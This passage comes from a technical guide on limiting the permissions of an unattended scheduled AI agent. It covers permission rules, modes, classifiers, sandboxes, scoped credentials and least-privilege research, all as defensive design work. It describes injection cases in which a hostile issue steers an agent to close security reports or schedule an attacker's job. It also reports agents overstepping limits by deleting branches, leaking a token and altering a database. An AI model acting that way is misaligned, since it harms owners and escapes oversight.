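If the owner of an OpenClaw version of nightly-triage had tested the job in the main session, the model would have received descriptions of only the two permitted skills. In the nightly run, it would also have received the descriptions of "stale-closer" and every other skill on the machine. The defect didn't grant tools directly, since the list only filters text. But the scheduled run would have used different instructions from the test, even though the configuration was correct and the test had succeeded.

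If the builder had treated a missing filter as "none", the same oversight would have left scheduled agents without any skills, and their owners would probably have complained within days. The developers had a good reason to keep the existing rule, since changing it would have taken all skills away from every agent whose owner had never written a list. But any new code that calls the builder without a filter will repeat the defect. The developers could prevent this by making the filter a required argument and having callers pass an explicit value for "all". Users would see no difference, and a developer who forgot the filter would get an error.

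### Starting from nothing in Claude Code

Claude Code comes closer to "absent means none" when the owner passes the `--bare` flag. As of 21 September 2026, bare mode skips automatic discovery of hooks, skills, custom commands, subagents (helper agents with their own context), plugins, MCP servers, auto memory and CLAUDE.md. The owner then adds back what the job needs.

Anthropic's *Run Claude Code programmatically*, as it stood in May 2026, lists flags for adding text to the system prompt, settings, MCP servers, custom agents and plugins. For skills, the September documentation describes an exception. If the owner names a directory with `--add-dir`, bare mode loads the skills in its `.claude/skills/` folder, but not the commands or agents stored beside them. A bare version of nightly-triage might start like this:

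```
claude --bare \
  -p "/issue-triage Label the open issues that have no triage label,
      then post one summary using the team-digest skill." \
  --add-dir ./triage-kit \
  --append-system-prompt-file ./triage-kit/triage-policy.md \
  --mcp-config ./triage-kit/servers.json
```

The `triage-kit` folder contains the two skills, the policy file and the definitions of two MCP servers. Claude Code replaces `/issue-triage` with that skill's text before the run begins. The model still has to open `team-digest` itself, but it has only two skills to choose from.

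In bare mode, Claude still has the shell and the tools for reading and editing files, in addition to anything the flags add. These tools are the riskiest part of what the run can do, and nightly-triage needs none of them. If the permission rules allow it, Claude could use the shell to read the CLAUDE.md that bare mode skipped, or to call GitHub's `gh` program with the owner's stored login. The owner has to remove the shell and file tools separately or deny their use.

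Bare mode also ignores the owner's Claude subscription login, so a job that uses Anthropic's own service needs an API key or a helper program that supplies one. This takes more setup, but if the team creates a key for this job alone, it can revoke that key without disrupting anyone's interactive work.

### A name is not an identity

The job definition permits a skill called "issue-triage", but any number of people can write a skill with that name. The Agent Skills format limits a name to 64 characters, allows only lowercase letters, digits and hyphens, and requires the name to match the skill's folder, but it doesn't require the name to be unique. The optional metadata can include an author and a version, but whoever writes the file fills those in, and a copy can list the same author and version.

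When a harness searches several places for a skill, the search order decides which skill a name refers to. OpenClaw searches six places. The workspace's `skills` folder ranks highest, followed by the user's personal folders, then the bundled skills and any extra directories. If the owner of nightly-triage installed "issue-triage" in a personal folder and someone later commits a folder of the same name to the workspace, the workspace version takes precedence. The job definition hasn't changed and still looks correct, but the job's instructions now come from whoever can merge changes into the workspace repository.

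Name matching can affect permissions as well as instructions. GitLab's *GHSA-7ff8-xjh3-mgh6* (2026), a security advisory dated 3 March, describes a flaw in OpenClaw's optional setting for approving the programs that skills use. With the setting on, OpenClaw could match a program to an approved skill by name without checking where the program was stored, so an unrelated program with the same name could run without the approval prompt the owner had asked for. The setting was off by default, and an attacker would already have needed some access to the machine. GitLab rates the severity as high (7 out of 10) and lists version 2026.2.23 as the fix.

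Fuller names remove some of the ambiguity. Claude Code refers to a plugin's skill as `plugin-name:skill-name`, as Anthropic's *Glossary* explains, and Warp accepts an organisation, a repository and a skill name together. The `load` list for nightly-triage would be better in that form:

```yaml
skills:
  load:
    - example/team-skills:issue-triage
    - example/team-skills:team-digest
```

A skill of the same name in another repository no longer matches. The text at that address can still change from one night to the next unless it is pinned to an exact version or content hash.

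### When explicit lists go stale

The strongest practical argument against explicit lists is that they need upkeep. If the team renames "team-digest", every job that lists the old name breaks. If the team moves its advice on security reports out of "issue-triage" into a new skill, nightly-triage won't load the new skill until somebody adds it. A job that inherits everything would have both skills available.

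A preflight check catches the broken names. Before Hermes calls the model for a scheduled job, it checks that the model provider's key is available, that the attached skills have the commands, variables and credential files they need, that the delivery targets exist, and that each MCP server in the job's own list supplies at least one tool. If a check fails, Hermes sets the job's status to `blocked_config`, sends one alert and doesn't call the model. It doesn't repeat the alert at every scheduled time, and a later healthy run resets it. The owner of nightly-triage would miss one digest and get one message about what to repair.

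Because stopping a job also has drawbacks, Hermes makes an exception for temporary faults. If an MCP server connected earlier and has dropped out only because of a network problem, Hermes runs the job with the remaining tools and records the missing server in the log. A server that has never connected, or whose credentials have been revoked, blocks the run. Owners can also turn the check off, in which case the run goes ahead and fails partway through.

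No automatic check can detect that a list of valid names no longer suits the job. If "issue-triage" still exists but no longer covers security reports, every name resolves but the labels are wrong. The `review_by` date is there so that someone rereads the two skill names, one policy file and handful of tools, and checks that they still match how the team works. When the date passes, the harness could warn the owner for two weeks and then pause the job. If the job watches for failed backups, a missed run could do more harm than an outdated list, so the harness should keep warning without pausing it.

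Inherited configuration goes stale too. An explicit list doesn't stop guidance from ageing, but it gives the reviewer a particular place to look.

A team with thirty jobs may prefer to keep one shared list of skills. If every job inherits the list, a skill that someone adds for one job reaches the other twenty-nine. If the list only limits which skills a job may name, an addition has no effect on a job until its owner names the skill, while a removal applies to every job at once. The team can then remove a skill that contains bad instructions by deleting one line, and the jobs that depend on it will fail their preflight checks before the next run starts.

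## Enforcing permissions when nobody can answer

The job definition for nightly-triage lists five tools and two connectors, but something has to hold the run to that list. Four layers can do it. The outside service checks the credential, the harness chooses which tools to offer, the permission rules settle individual calls, and a sandbox limits the files and network addresses that a process can reach. An action happens only if every layer lets it through, so the effective permissions of a run are an intersection:

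$$E = C \cap T \cap R \cap S$$

Here C is the set of actions the credentials allow, T the set the available tools can carry out, R the set that the rules approve (or that a person or classifier approves in their place), and S the set the sandbox permits. Suppose the owner's GitHub token allows pushing code, but nightly-triage has no tool that can push. Pushing is in C but not in T, so the run can't do it. A mistake in one layer does no harm if another layer still excludes the action.

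### What each layer checks

The formula holds only if each layer checks every action it is meant to cover. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code version 2.1.292, permission rules apply to nearly every tool, but the sandbox applies only to shell commands and the processes they start. The sandbox doesn't cover calls to MCP servers, so if the owner of nightly-triage blocks all network access in it, the run can still post to the chat channel through the connector.

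A more exact version of the formula allows for this. Let $D_i$ be the actions that layer $i$ checks, and $P_i$ the actions it permits:

$$E = \bigcap_i \left(P_i \cup \overline{D_i}\right)$$

The term $\overline{D_i}$ stands for everything the layer doesn't check, all of which gets through that layer. Nous Research describes the Hermes setting `HERMES_WRITE_SAFE_ROOT` as restricting two named file tools to folders the owner lists. This limits where a job can write if it can write only through those two tools, but a job that has a terminal also needs a sandbox.

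The layers also check individual calls rather than the outcomes the owner cares about. To stop nightly-triage from closing issues, the owner has to block every call that could close one, whether through the tracker connector or the `gh` program. With the five tools in the job definition, a reviewer can confirm this in a minute. The best reason to leave out a general shell is that nobody can list every call it makes possible.

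### Deny, then ask, then allow

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. A deny rule refuses a call, an ask rule requires a person's approval, and an allow rule approves a call in advance. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. Suppose a Claude Code version of nightly-triage ends up with these rules from its various settings files:

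```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny":  ["Bash(gh *)"],
    "ask":   ["mcp__chat__*"],
    "allow": [
      "mcp__tracker__add_label",
      "mcp__chat__post_digest",
      "Bash(gh issue view *)"
    ]
  }
}
```

`Bash` is the shell tool, and names starting with `mcp__` are tools from the two connectors, here called `tracker` and `chat`. During the night, the model attempts four calls.

| Call | Rules that match | Result |
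|---|---|---|
| Add a label through the tracker connector | Allow | Claude Code carries it out |
| Run `gh issue view 412` | Deny and allow | Claude Code refuses it |
| Post the digest | Ask and allow | Claude Code needs approval, and nobody is there to give it |
| Assign an issue through the tracker connector | None | The permission mode decides |

The second result may surprise the owner, who wrote an allow rule for exactly that command. In Claude Code, a deny rule overrides an allow rule even when the allow rule is more specific, so the broad denial of `gh` blocks `gh issue view`. Some other systems, such as internet routing tables, apply the most specific rule instead. The command would still be blocked if the two rules came from different files, since no level of settings can allow what another level denies.

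This order makes a deny list easy to audit, because a reviewer doesn't have to check whether an allow rule weakens it. But the owner can't write "no `gh` commands except this one", though nightly-triage can read the issue through the connector instead. For file paths, the owner can make limited exceptions by adding a pattern that starts with `!` to a deny list. The pattern exempts the files it matches, but only from earlier rules in the same list.

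The digest fails because of the ask rule. Somebody may have added that rule for daytime use, when a person could review each message before it went out. At night nobody can approve the message, so the rule blocks it despite the allow rule for `post_digest`. The owner can narrow the ask rule or write a hook that answers permission requests in a person's place.

Anthropic describes extensions called mods that can take part in Claude Code's permission check. An installed mod can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block if the machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login. Sessions that run on an API key meet the login condition, so this will apply to many scheduled jobs. Their owners should treat every installed mod as part of the permission configuration.

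### Removing, refusing and approving

A deny rule that only names a tool, such as `Bash`, removes the tool from the model's context, so Claude never sees it and can't plan to use it. A rule with a pattern, such as `Bash(gh *)`, leaves the tool in place and refuses matching calls when Claude attempts them. An allow rule doesn't remove any tools, so the tracker's tool for closing issues remains visible to Claude unless the owner denies it.

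Removing a tool makes sense when the job never needs it. The model wastes no turns on calls that will fail, and the restriction doesn't depend on pattern matching. But removal leaves less evidence. If a hostile issue pushes the model towards closing security reports, a refused call would show the owner that something had gone wrong. With the tool removed, there may be no record of the attempt.

A spelling mistake can undo either kind of denial. Claude Code warns at startup if a deny or ask rule names an unknown tool, but it skips this check for names that contain an underscore, as all MCP tool names do. If the owner denies `mcp__tracker__close_isue`, the real tool stays available and no warning appears. A preflight check could catch this by comparing each rule with the tools the connectors supply.

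### Requests that no rule settles

The call to assign an issue matched no rule, so a harness needs some other way to resolve it. Hermes once approved such requests. The Hermes developer teknium1 (2026) explains in *feat*, a code change of 19 April, that scheduled jobs had silently approved every dangerous command because no user was present to approve them. The change added a setting, `cron_mode`, which defaults to "deny" and can be set to "approve" to restore the old behaviour. Nous Research's *Security*, an undated guide, lists a similar setting with the same default for sessions started by webhooks.

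In Hermes, setting `cron_mode` to "deny" can block only shell commands that would otherwise need approval. Hermes requests approval when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns, which includes recursive deletion and dropping a database table. The published patterns don't include closing or assigning an issue with `gh`, so if a Hermes version of nightly-triage had a terminal, it could apparently do both without triggering the setting. Any pattern that a person has chosen to "always" allow also stays approved during scheduled runs.

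Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode is closer to an allowlist. According to Anthropic's documentation for version 2.1.311, it denies every call that would otherwise prompt a person, including calls that match an ask rule. It would block nightly-triage from assigning the issue, but the job would carry on with its labels. Some actions still run without an allow rule, including read-only shell commands and file reads in the working directory. This is mostly harmless for this job, though the model could read a CLAUDE.md that the owner had meant to leave out.

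The owner should also check that the mode is in effect. Cloud sessions ignore a settings file that selects `dontAsk`, without warning. If the owner moves nightly-triage from a laptop to a cloud task, the job may start in a more permissive mode even though the file hasn't changed.

Claude Code also has an option, `--permission-prompts none`, which works alongside whichever mode the owner chooses. Anthropic introduced it in version 2.1.259 for runs with nobody available to answer prompts. Claude Code first applies the rules, hooks and mode, then denies any request they leave unresolved. It tells Claude that nobody can approve the request and that it should not retry. It also removes tools that need a person's answer, and lists the denials in the final result.

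This option matters most when a separate program handles permission requests between Claude Code and the user. Such a program may forward each request to someone's phone and wait for a reply, so a job running at two in the morning could hang until that person wakes up. With the option set, Claude Code doesn't send requests to the program. In a plain `-p` run with no such program, Claude Code would deny the request anyway, so the option's main benefit is the instruction not to retry.

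### Letting a classifier decide

In auto mode, a classifier would judge the call to assign an issue. Claude Code first applies the rules, then approves read-only actions and most edits in the working directory, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. It also suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that covers every shell command, because they would approve the riskiest calls before the classifier could review them.

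In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, the classifier receives the user's messages, CLAUDE.md and most tool calls, but not tool results. Text in a hostile issue therefore can't reach the classifier directly, although it can influence the tool call that the classifier judges. A change to CLAUDE.md may also affect what the classifier approves, so in this mode the owner can't review permissions separately from instructions.

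The prompt for nightly-triage includes the line "Do not close, assign or edit any issue". The classifier treats such statements as reasons to block, so it would probably block an attempt to assign the issue. But Claude Code doesn't store the statement as a rule. The classifier rereads it from the conversation at each check, so the boundary can be lost when a summary replaces older messages. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when the boundary must be guaranteed.

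The classifier also applies general standards that may not fit a particular job. By default, it allows Claude to push to most branches of its working repository, including the main branch. That makes sense for a developer's session, but nightly-triage has no reason to push anything, and its prompt doesn't mention pushing. If the run had a shell and a credential with push access, the classifier might well approve a push. Denying the whole shell tool or making the code credential read-only would prevent this.

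In an interactive session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. A `-p` run usually has nobody to ask, so Claude Code refuses the action and lets Claude keep working. A run misled by a hostile issue could keep attempting blocked calls until it reaches another limit. Claude Code can report each denial in its output stream, so the owner can have a small program count them and stop the run after, say, five.

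Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, presents the classifier as a balance between avoiding harmful actions and sparing users interruptions. An unattended job has nobody to interrupt, so it gains less from the classifier. The classifier is still useful for a job whose steps the owner can't predict, such as investigating a failed build, where a fixed allowlist would block much of the legitimate work. Nightly-triage repeats the same few steps every night, so `dontAsk` with a short allowlist is the better choice. Anthropic also warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

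### Broad permissions inside a sandbox

The remaining option is to skip approval and rely on isolation. Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode would assign the issue immediately. Deny rules still apply in this mode, but allow rules have no effect because almost nothing still needs approval. Anthropic says to use the mode only in an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine without internet access, and warns that it offers no protection against prompt injection.

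This approach suits jobs whose commands nobody could list beforehand, such as upgrading a project's software libraries and repairing whatever breaks. Such a job may run a hundred commands, and each wrongly refused one could waste the night's run. If the job works in a disposable copy of the code with no credentials and no network, the worst it can do is ruin the copy. Hermes likewise skips its dangerous-command checks in container backends because a destructive command there can't harm the host machine.

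A sandbox can also enforce limits on file and network access that command rules can't, because the operating system applies those limits however a command is phrased. The same program can run in forms that a text pattern doesn't match. Anthropic explains that a `Bash` rule matches the text of a command and covers the form Claude usually writes, but is not a security boundary around the program. Nous Research likewise says that Hermes's deny rules are no substitute for containment. Text rules are still useful against ordinary mistakes.

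But nightly-triage does all its useful work outside the sandbox, labeling issues on the issue tracker's servers and posting a digest to the chat service. A container would protect the owner's laptop, which the job has little need to touch, and leave the tracker and the channel as exposed as before.

Anthropic reports incidents from its internal log that show the same problem. Its agents deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager models rather than to attackers. Each involved services outside the agent's workspace, and a sandbox that let the agent use working credentials for those services would not have prevented any of them. The company doesn't say how common such incidents are.

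Broad approval is reasonable for actions whose effects stay inside the sandbox, but each credential or connector given to the agent needs its own limit. If a job that upgrades libraries must open a pull request, a separate step can hold the token and do only that, after the agent has finished.

Turning on Claude Code's sandbox also changes the rules layer. By default, most sandboxed shell commands run without approval, even if an ask rule covers the whole shell tool, because Anthropic treats the sandbox as a substitute for the approval prompt. This makes S smaller but can make R larger. Deny rules and more specific ask rules still apply. By default, Claude Code can also retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox with approval, which an allow rule may already have given. For an unattended job, the owner should turn on strict sandbox mode, which disables the retry.

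### Ceilings on the owner's authority

Since nightly-triage acts through its owner's accounts, the most dependable limit is one that the outside service enforces. A credential that covers only issues in one repository still restricts the agent if somebody misconfigures the harness. But services don't always offer a credential as narrow as the job. If the tracker's narrowest token allows both labelling and closing, the tool list has to exclude closing.

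Some services can instead limit what an agent may do with a person's account. Snowflake, a cloud data company, calls this feature Restricted Session Scopes. An administrator lists the privileges and roles that agent sessions may use, and Snowflake applies the list whenever it detects an agent. A scope can remove privileges that the user holds but can't add any. In Snowflake's example, agents can read data across the whole account but write only to one sandbox database, and they can't take on administrative roles or the role that reveals personal data.

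In Snowflake's coding agent, administrators can set a scope for an account or for one user, and users can set a further scope for a single session. The session's permissions are $U \cap A \cap O$, where $U$ is what the user may do, $A$ is the administrator's scope, and $O$ is the user's own scope. Snowflake advises anyone who runs the agent in bypass mode to set a scope first.

A similar ceiling of "read issues and set labels" on the issue tracker would keep nightly-triage's permissions the same when its owner's role changes, without anyone having to edit the job. Otherwise, if the team makes the owner a repository administrator, a job that works through the owner's account gains administrator permissions too.

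The ceiling covers only sessions that Snowflake identifies as agentic. These include its own agents, MCP integrations, and outside agents that identify themselves when they sign in. An organisation must therefore ensure that each scheduled job signs in as an agent. Snowflake's product announcement describes how early customers configured their scopes but gives no count of the harmful actions the scopes stopped.

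Glean, which sells workplace search and AI agents, lets administrators choose which write tools may run in the background without confirmation, according to its undated guide *Security Best Practices for Scheduled Triggers Agents*. All other write tools either require a person's confirmation or can't run in the background. Each run has the access of the user who runs it, regardless of who created the agent, so the administrators' choice of write tools further restricts what the agent can do with that user's permissions.

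This arrangement fits nightly-triage well. The job reads many issues but writes in only three ways: it adds labels, saves a draft and posts one message. An administrator can examine three writing tools properly, but is more likely to rush through a long list that mixes reads and writes. Reading still needs limits, since a job with access to private documents could repeat their contents in a public channel.

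Glean also recommends fixing the exact destination of each write, such as a channel ID, in the agent's configuration. Claude Code's rules can't easily do this for a connector. An allow rule can name a general posting tool but can't restrict it to one channel. A deny rule passed on the command line can match a particular channel, but the owner would have to deny every channel except the right one. A hook can check the channel before each call. A posting tool bound to `triage-summaries` avoids the problem, as Hardy's capabilities would.

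Glean also suggests capping the number of items a run may change. The intersection formula evaluates each call separately, so it treats the 400th label the same as the first. If the repository normally gets 20 new issues a day, a cap of 60 labels leaves room for a busy day and limits the clean-up if a run goes wrong.

### Jobs that schedule jobs

An agent with a tool for creating scheduled jobs can get around all of these limits, because a new job may have its own limits. As of 24 November 2026, Nous Research says that Hermes withholds this tool from scheduled runs by default to prevent runaway scheduling loops. If every job created one more job like itself each night, a single job would become 1,024 after ten nights.

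A single extra job is harder to notice than a loop, which at least shows up on the bill. Suppose an attacker files an issue that gets nightly-triage to schedule a second job with a prompt the attacker wrote. The maintainers delete the issue the next morning, but the second job keeps running. Hermes scans new job prompts for known injection patterns, which will catch some attempts. If the owner sets `allow_agent_scheduling` to true, a job that an agent creates goes into the same file as the owner's jobs and has no special ownership.

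The setting has legitimate uses. A job might schedule one follow-up after a slow build, or watch for an event, report it once and then delete itself. Neither requires the full control over every job that Hermes's setting gives. A harness could instead let a run delete its own job, or schedule a single follow-up that expires and has no more tools than the run that created it.

PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, has a similar default in its `RunPolicy`. Before a scheduled run begins, the policy removes the `cronjob` tool and tools for interactive messaging. However, if an owner supplies a new list of forbidden tools, it replaces the default list. An owner who forbids the shell and the file system to make a job safer therefore gives it back the ability to schedule jobs. PraisonAI warns about this in an undated guide and tells owners to add to the default list, but an example elsewhere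 in the guide replaces it.

### Narrower grants for subagents

An agent can also pass work to a subagent during a run. The subagent should receive only the permissions that its part of the task needs, and never more than its parent has. If the parent grants the set of permissions $G$, the subagent's permissions are $E_{child} = E_{parent} \cap G$.

For nightly-triage, a subagent could read the issues with `read_issue` as its only tool and return issue numbers and proposed labels. The parent would apply the labels without reading the issues. A hostile instruction in an issue would then reach a model that can't label, post or close anything. It could still cause a wrong label, but the parent's harness can reject any label outside the team's fixed set. The digest is harder to protect because a useful summary has to carry some of the issues' text back to the parent.

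In Claude Code, a deny rule such as `Agent(Explore)` prevents Claude from using the Explore subagent. The rule controls only which subagents Claude may start, so the owner has to limit their tools separately. In auto mode, the classifier reviews the task before a subagent starts and applies the parent's rules to each action the subagent takes. Claude Code ignores any permission mode set in the subagent's own file, so the file can't give the subagent a looser mode.

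The classifier also reviews the subagent's work and final report before the parent reads the report. If it flags a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a security warning at the top. A person watching the session could read the warning and stop the work, but at night only the parent model receives it. For a job that handles text from strangers, the harness should withhold a flagged report and mark the run as failed.

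## Measuring whether permissions fit the task

The enforcement layers determine what nightly-triage can do, but a harness enforces a bad permission list as strictly as a good one. To judge the list, someone has to compare it with what the job needs.

### Two kinds of error

Over-permission is access that a run has but doesn't need. Under-permission is the reverse: the run needs some access and doesn't have it. If $G$ is the set of permissions granted and $N$ the set needed, two fractions measure these errors:

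$$\text{precision} = \frac{|G \cap N|}{|G|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap N|}{|N|}$$

Over-permission lowers precision, and under-permission lowers recall. Suppose an early draft of nightly-triage, before its owner cut it to five tools, granted 12 permissions, and six of them were among the eight the job needed.

| Group | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Granted and needed (6) | Search issues, read an issue, read its comments, list the labels, add a label, post to the team's channel |
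| Granted but not needed (6) | Close issues, assign issues, edit issues, push code, read the owner's mail, send mail |
| Needed but not granted (2) | Save a draft, open an attached crash log |

Precision is 6/12, or 0.50, and recall is 6/8, or 0.75.

The two missing permissions cause trouble early. Every night the harness blocks the model from saving the draft, so if the chat service is down, the team loses that night's summary. When an issue comes with a crash log, the model has to choose a label without reading the log. In an interactive session, the owner would see a permission prompt and approve it. The six unneeded permissions may do no harm for a year, because a job that never pushes code works equally well with permission to push. They matter when the model misreads an instruction or follows one in a hostile issue.

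How much tight limits hinder an agent also depends on the model. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a framework that applies three increasingly strict policies to an existing set of coding tasks. The policies limit network access, file access and privileges, and the operating system enforces them on every process the agent starts. In its tests of 12 coding agents, the effects on performance and cost varied by model. An owner who moves a tightly limited job to a new model should therefore retest it.

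Precision and recall give "send mail" the same weight as "list the labels", although sending mail could do far more damage. They also depend on how the owner counts permissions. If the owner treats the mailbox connector as one permission, the draft's precision rises to 6/11, or 0.55. If the connector has 20 tools and the owner counts each, precision for the same job falls to 6/30, or 0.20. Scores are therefore not comparable between studies that count permissions differently or use different tasks.

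There may also be no single correct $N$. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that a task can have two minimal sets of permissions, neither of which contains the other. In its example from Microsoft Graph, an interface to Microsoft's online services, either of two permissions is enough for the task, and Microsoft assigns both the same privilege level. Nightly-triage might be able to post through the chat connector or through a web address that accepts messages for one channel. If a benchmark lists only the connector as correct, an agent that chooses the web address scores lower on both precision and recall, even though its choice is valid.

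*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege. It recommends measuring false denials, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks a mechanism prevents. False denials are especially important in unattended jobs because nobody is there to overrule them.

### A person or a model writes the list

The owner knows the job's purpose, so the obvious starting point is for the owner to list the required permissions by hand. This is quick with five tools. But a service may divide its functions into dozens of permissions with similar names, and owners who lose patience tend to grant too many. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) observe in *MiniScope* that people who configure custom agents by hand often give them more permissions than they need for convenience, sometimes even full privileges.

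A model can draft the list instead. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng et al., 2026) tests how well models do this with AuthBench, a set of 120 terminal tasks. The model sees the instruction and the environment, and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Executable checks test whether the agent can finish the task under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeds.

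Yan and colleagues found that frontier models often wrote policies that left out access a later step needed and also included access that was sensitive or that no step used. This makes the errors hard for an owner to correct by assuming that a model is simply too cautious or too generous. More reasoning before the answer didn't fix the errors. It made each model fail more consistently in its own way, either by granting broad access that exposed sensitive files or by writing a tight policy that broke the task.

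Their explanation is that a model writing a policy in one pass has to find all the necessary access while rejecting everything unnecessary. They instead have the model first simulate the task from start to finish and list all the access it would use, then check whether the task justifies each entry and how sensitive it is. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had tended to write tight policies, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

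The owner of nightly-triage could use the same procedure, then ask for the step that justifies each entry. A person can check "add a label, because step three applies labels" much faster than a bare tool name. The gain may differ in size for nightly-triage, because AuthBench covers files on one machine, while nightly-triage depends mainly on permissions at the issue tracker and the chat service.

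A model that judges each call as it happens also makes errors. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), Anthropic's two-stage classifier missed 17% of a curated set of 52 overeager actions, or about nine. Because the set was curated, it doesn't show how often such actions occur in ordinary runs.

### Calculating the smallest set

If the planned calls are already known, software can work out the permissions they need without a model's judgement. MiniScope does this for services that use OAuth, a protocol that lets a program act on a user's account without the user's password. Each service defines OAuth scopes, which are named sets of permitted calls. MiniScope reads the published list of calls in each scope and arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, placing one scope below another if the second includes every call in the first.

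The agent then submits its plan, and MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call in it. Let $x_v$ be 1 if it selects scope $v$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{minimise} \sum_v \text{cost}(v)\,x_v \quad \text{so that at least one selected scope covers each planned call}$$

A scope's weight is the number of calls it permits. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately is simpler but can give a worse answer when scopes overlap. Zhu and colleagues found that 24 of Google Calendar's 37 calls are available by more than one route through the hierarchy.

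Suppose the issue tracker has a reading scope with four calls, a labelling scope with five, and a triage scope with six that includes both reading and labelling. Taking the narrowest scope for each call selects the first two, for a total of nine calls. MiniScope would select the triage scope because it has only six. But if one of those six calls closes issues, the owner of nightly-triage should prefer the first two scopes despite their higher total. MiniScope's cost model counts calls and ignores how much harm each could do. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute another cost model, but *Incomparable Minima* points out that they don't discuss whether the best answer is unique.

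The MiniScope evaluation used ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Notion, with between 32 and 247 calls each. A language model wrote the user requests because real ones were scarce and private. In the baseline, language models tried to choose the minimal permissions. Proprietary models reached 70–83% of optimality and open-source models 20–34%. Since the solver's cost model apparently defines the optimum, some of that shortfall may reflect different judgements about which scope is narrower. The solver also identified six over-privileged deployments among real connectors. MiniScope added no more than 7% to the running time.

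MiniScope calculates the minimum permissions for the agent's plan, which may differ from the minimum for the owner's task. If a hostile issue leads the model to add "close all security reports" to the plan, the solver finds the smallest permission for closing them. MiniScope relies on the user to notice the new permission request and decline it. An unattended version would have to calculate the permissions beforehand, from a plan the owner has reviewed, and refuse any later addition. MiniScope also can't stop misuse within a granted scope, such as applying a false label.

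*PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, proposes granting permissions more narrowly than OAuth scopes do. Submitting a task would authorise only the particular operations it implies, such as transferring $100 to Bob, rather than transfers in general. For nightly-triage, that could mean permission to send one message to one channel. Permission to apply labels is harder to narrow because the owner writes the prompt before the issues exist, so the authorisation has to cover a range of labels on a range of issues. *Authorization Architectures* cautions that dividing a task into operations can be ambiguous, and that someone who manipulates the prompt could obtain more access than the user intended. The risk of manipulation is smaller for a scheduled job whose prompt the owner has fixed.

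### What a supervised trial records

The owner could instead run nightly-triage under supervision for two weeks with broad permissions, record every permission it uses, and grant exactly those. This way, the owner doesn't have to work out beforehand what the task needs, and the record includes needs they would have forgotten to list. But this method can grant permissions the task doesn't need and omit ones it does.

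First, it misses legitimate needs that arise rarely. Suppose an issue with a crash log arrives on one night in 30 on average, independently of other nights. The chance that a 14-night trial includes none is

$$\left(\frac{29}{30}\right)^{14} \approx 0.62$$

The trial is therefore more likely than not to leave out permission to open crash logs. The owner would need to run it for 89 nights to bring that chance below 5%. Needs that arise only at certain times of year are harder to catch. A trial in March can't show that the job reads a different list of labels during the December code freeze, however many issues it processes. Someone has to add such cases from knowledge of the work, or include invented issues in the trial that trigger them.

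Second, a trial can make unnecessary permissions look necessary. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose, more than 30% of the time, a more privileged tool than they needed. If the model in the trial edits an issue's whole record to attach one label, the log shows that it used the editing permission. An owner who copies the log into the job definition then gives that permission to every later run, even though the task doesn't need it.

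*Aletheia* (2026) directly tests which permissions are needed, using rule files that guide coding agents in a repository. It extracts the permissions that a rule requests and runs the agent once with all of them. It then repeats the task, removing one permission each time, and checks whether the result still passes the functional tests. The rule's text stays the same throughout, because deleting the instruction along with the permission would change the agent's task. If an action is refused during a run, that doesn't prove the permission is needed, since the agent may change its plan and still finish the job properly.

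On the early draft of nightly-triage, this would take 13 runs against a test copy of the tracker and would probably show that the editing permission is unnecessary. But two permissions can substitute for each other. If the job can read issues through either the connector or the `gh` program, it passes with either one removed, and an owner who then removes both will break the job. After removing any permissions, the owner should therefore test the job with only the remaining ones. Models also vary from run to run, so one success after a removal is weak evidence that the permission is unnecessary. And if no test issue includes a crash log, the log permission will look unnecessary here too.

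### Choices made by people who were present

A supervised trial also produces a record of approvals, but these may not reliably show what the owner wants the job to do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* reports one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That percentage alone could mean that most requests were reasonable or that people stopped reading them, and it doesn't show whether the task needed the action.

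Even a careful approval has limited relevance to a scheduled job. The person who gave it at the keyboard could see which issue the agent wanted to change, watch what it did next and undo a mistake, but nobody can do these things while nightly-triage runs.

Refusals during a supervised trial are a better guide to unattended permissions than approvals are. If people won't let an agent email outsiders while they watch, that is a good reason not to let it do so unattended. An owner can reasonably turn refusals from the trial into deny rules, while treating approvals only as candidates for the allowlist.

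Zhu and colleagues also simulated three months of Gmail use with different user personas, and found that MiniScope would ask for confirmation in 18% to 60% of cases, depending on the persona. The simulation estimates how often people would face a prompt, but it can't show how real users would answer, let alone what they would want to happen overnight.

### Deriving permissions from a skill

The instructions in "issue-triage" already describe the steps of the job, so they could also be used to set its permissions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) uses this idea to train a main agent to choose permissions for its subagents. A log of a successful run shows what a subagent accessed but not what it needed, whereas a written procedure links each step to particular tools and files.

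A model generates a concrete task and a step-by-step procedure from each skill. A teacher agent follows the procedure, delegates some steps to subagents, and states which tools and files each may use. The harness enforces those limits during the run, so a missing permission can make the step fail. A judge model then examines the result without seeing the procedure. Of 4,413 runs, 2,871 passed every check and became training examples. The researchers removed the procedures from these examples so that the trained agent would have to infer suitable permissions from the task alone.

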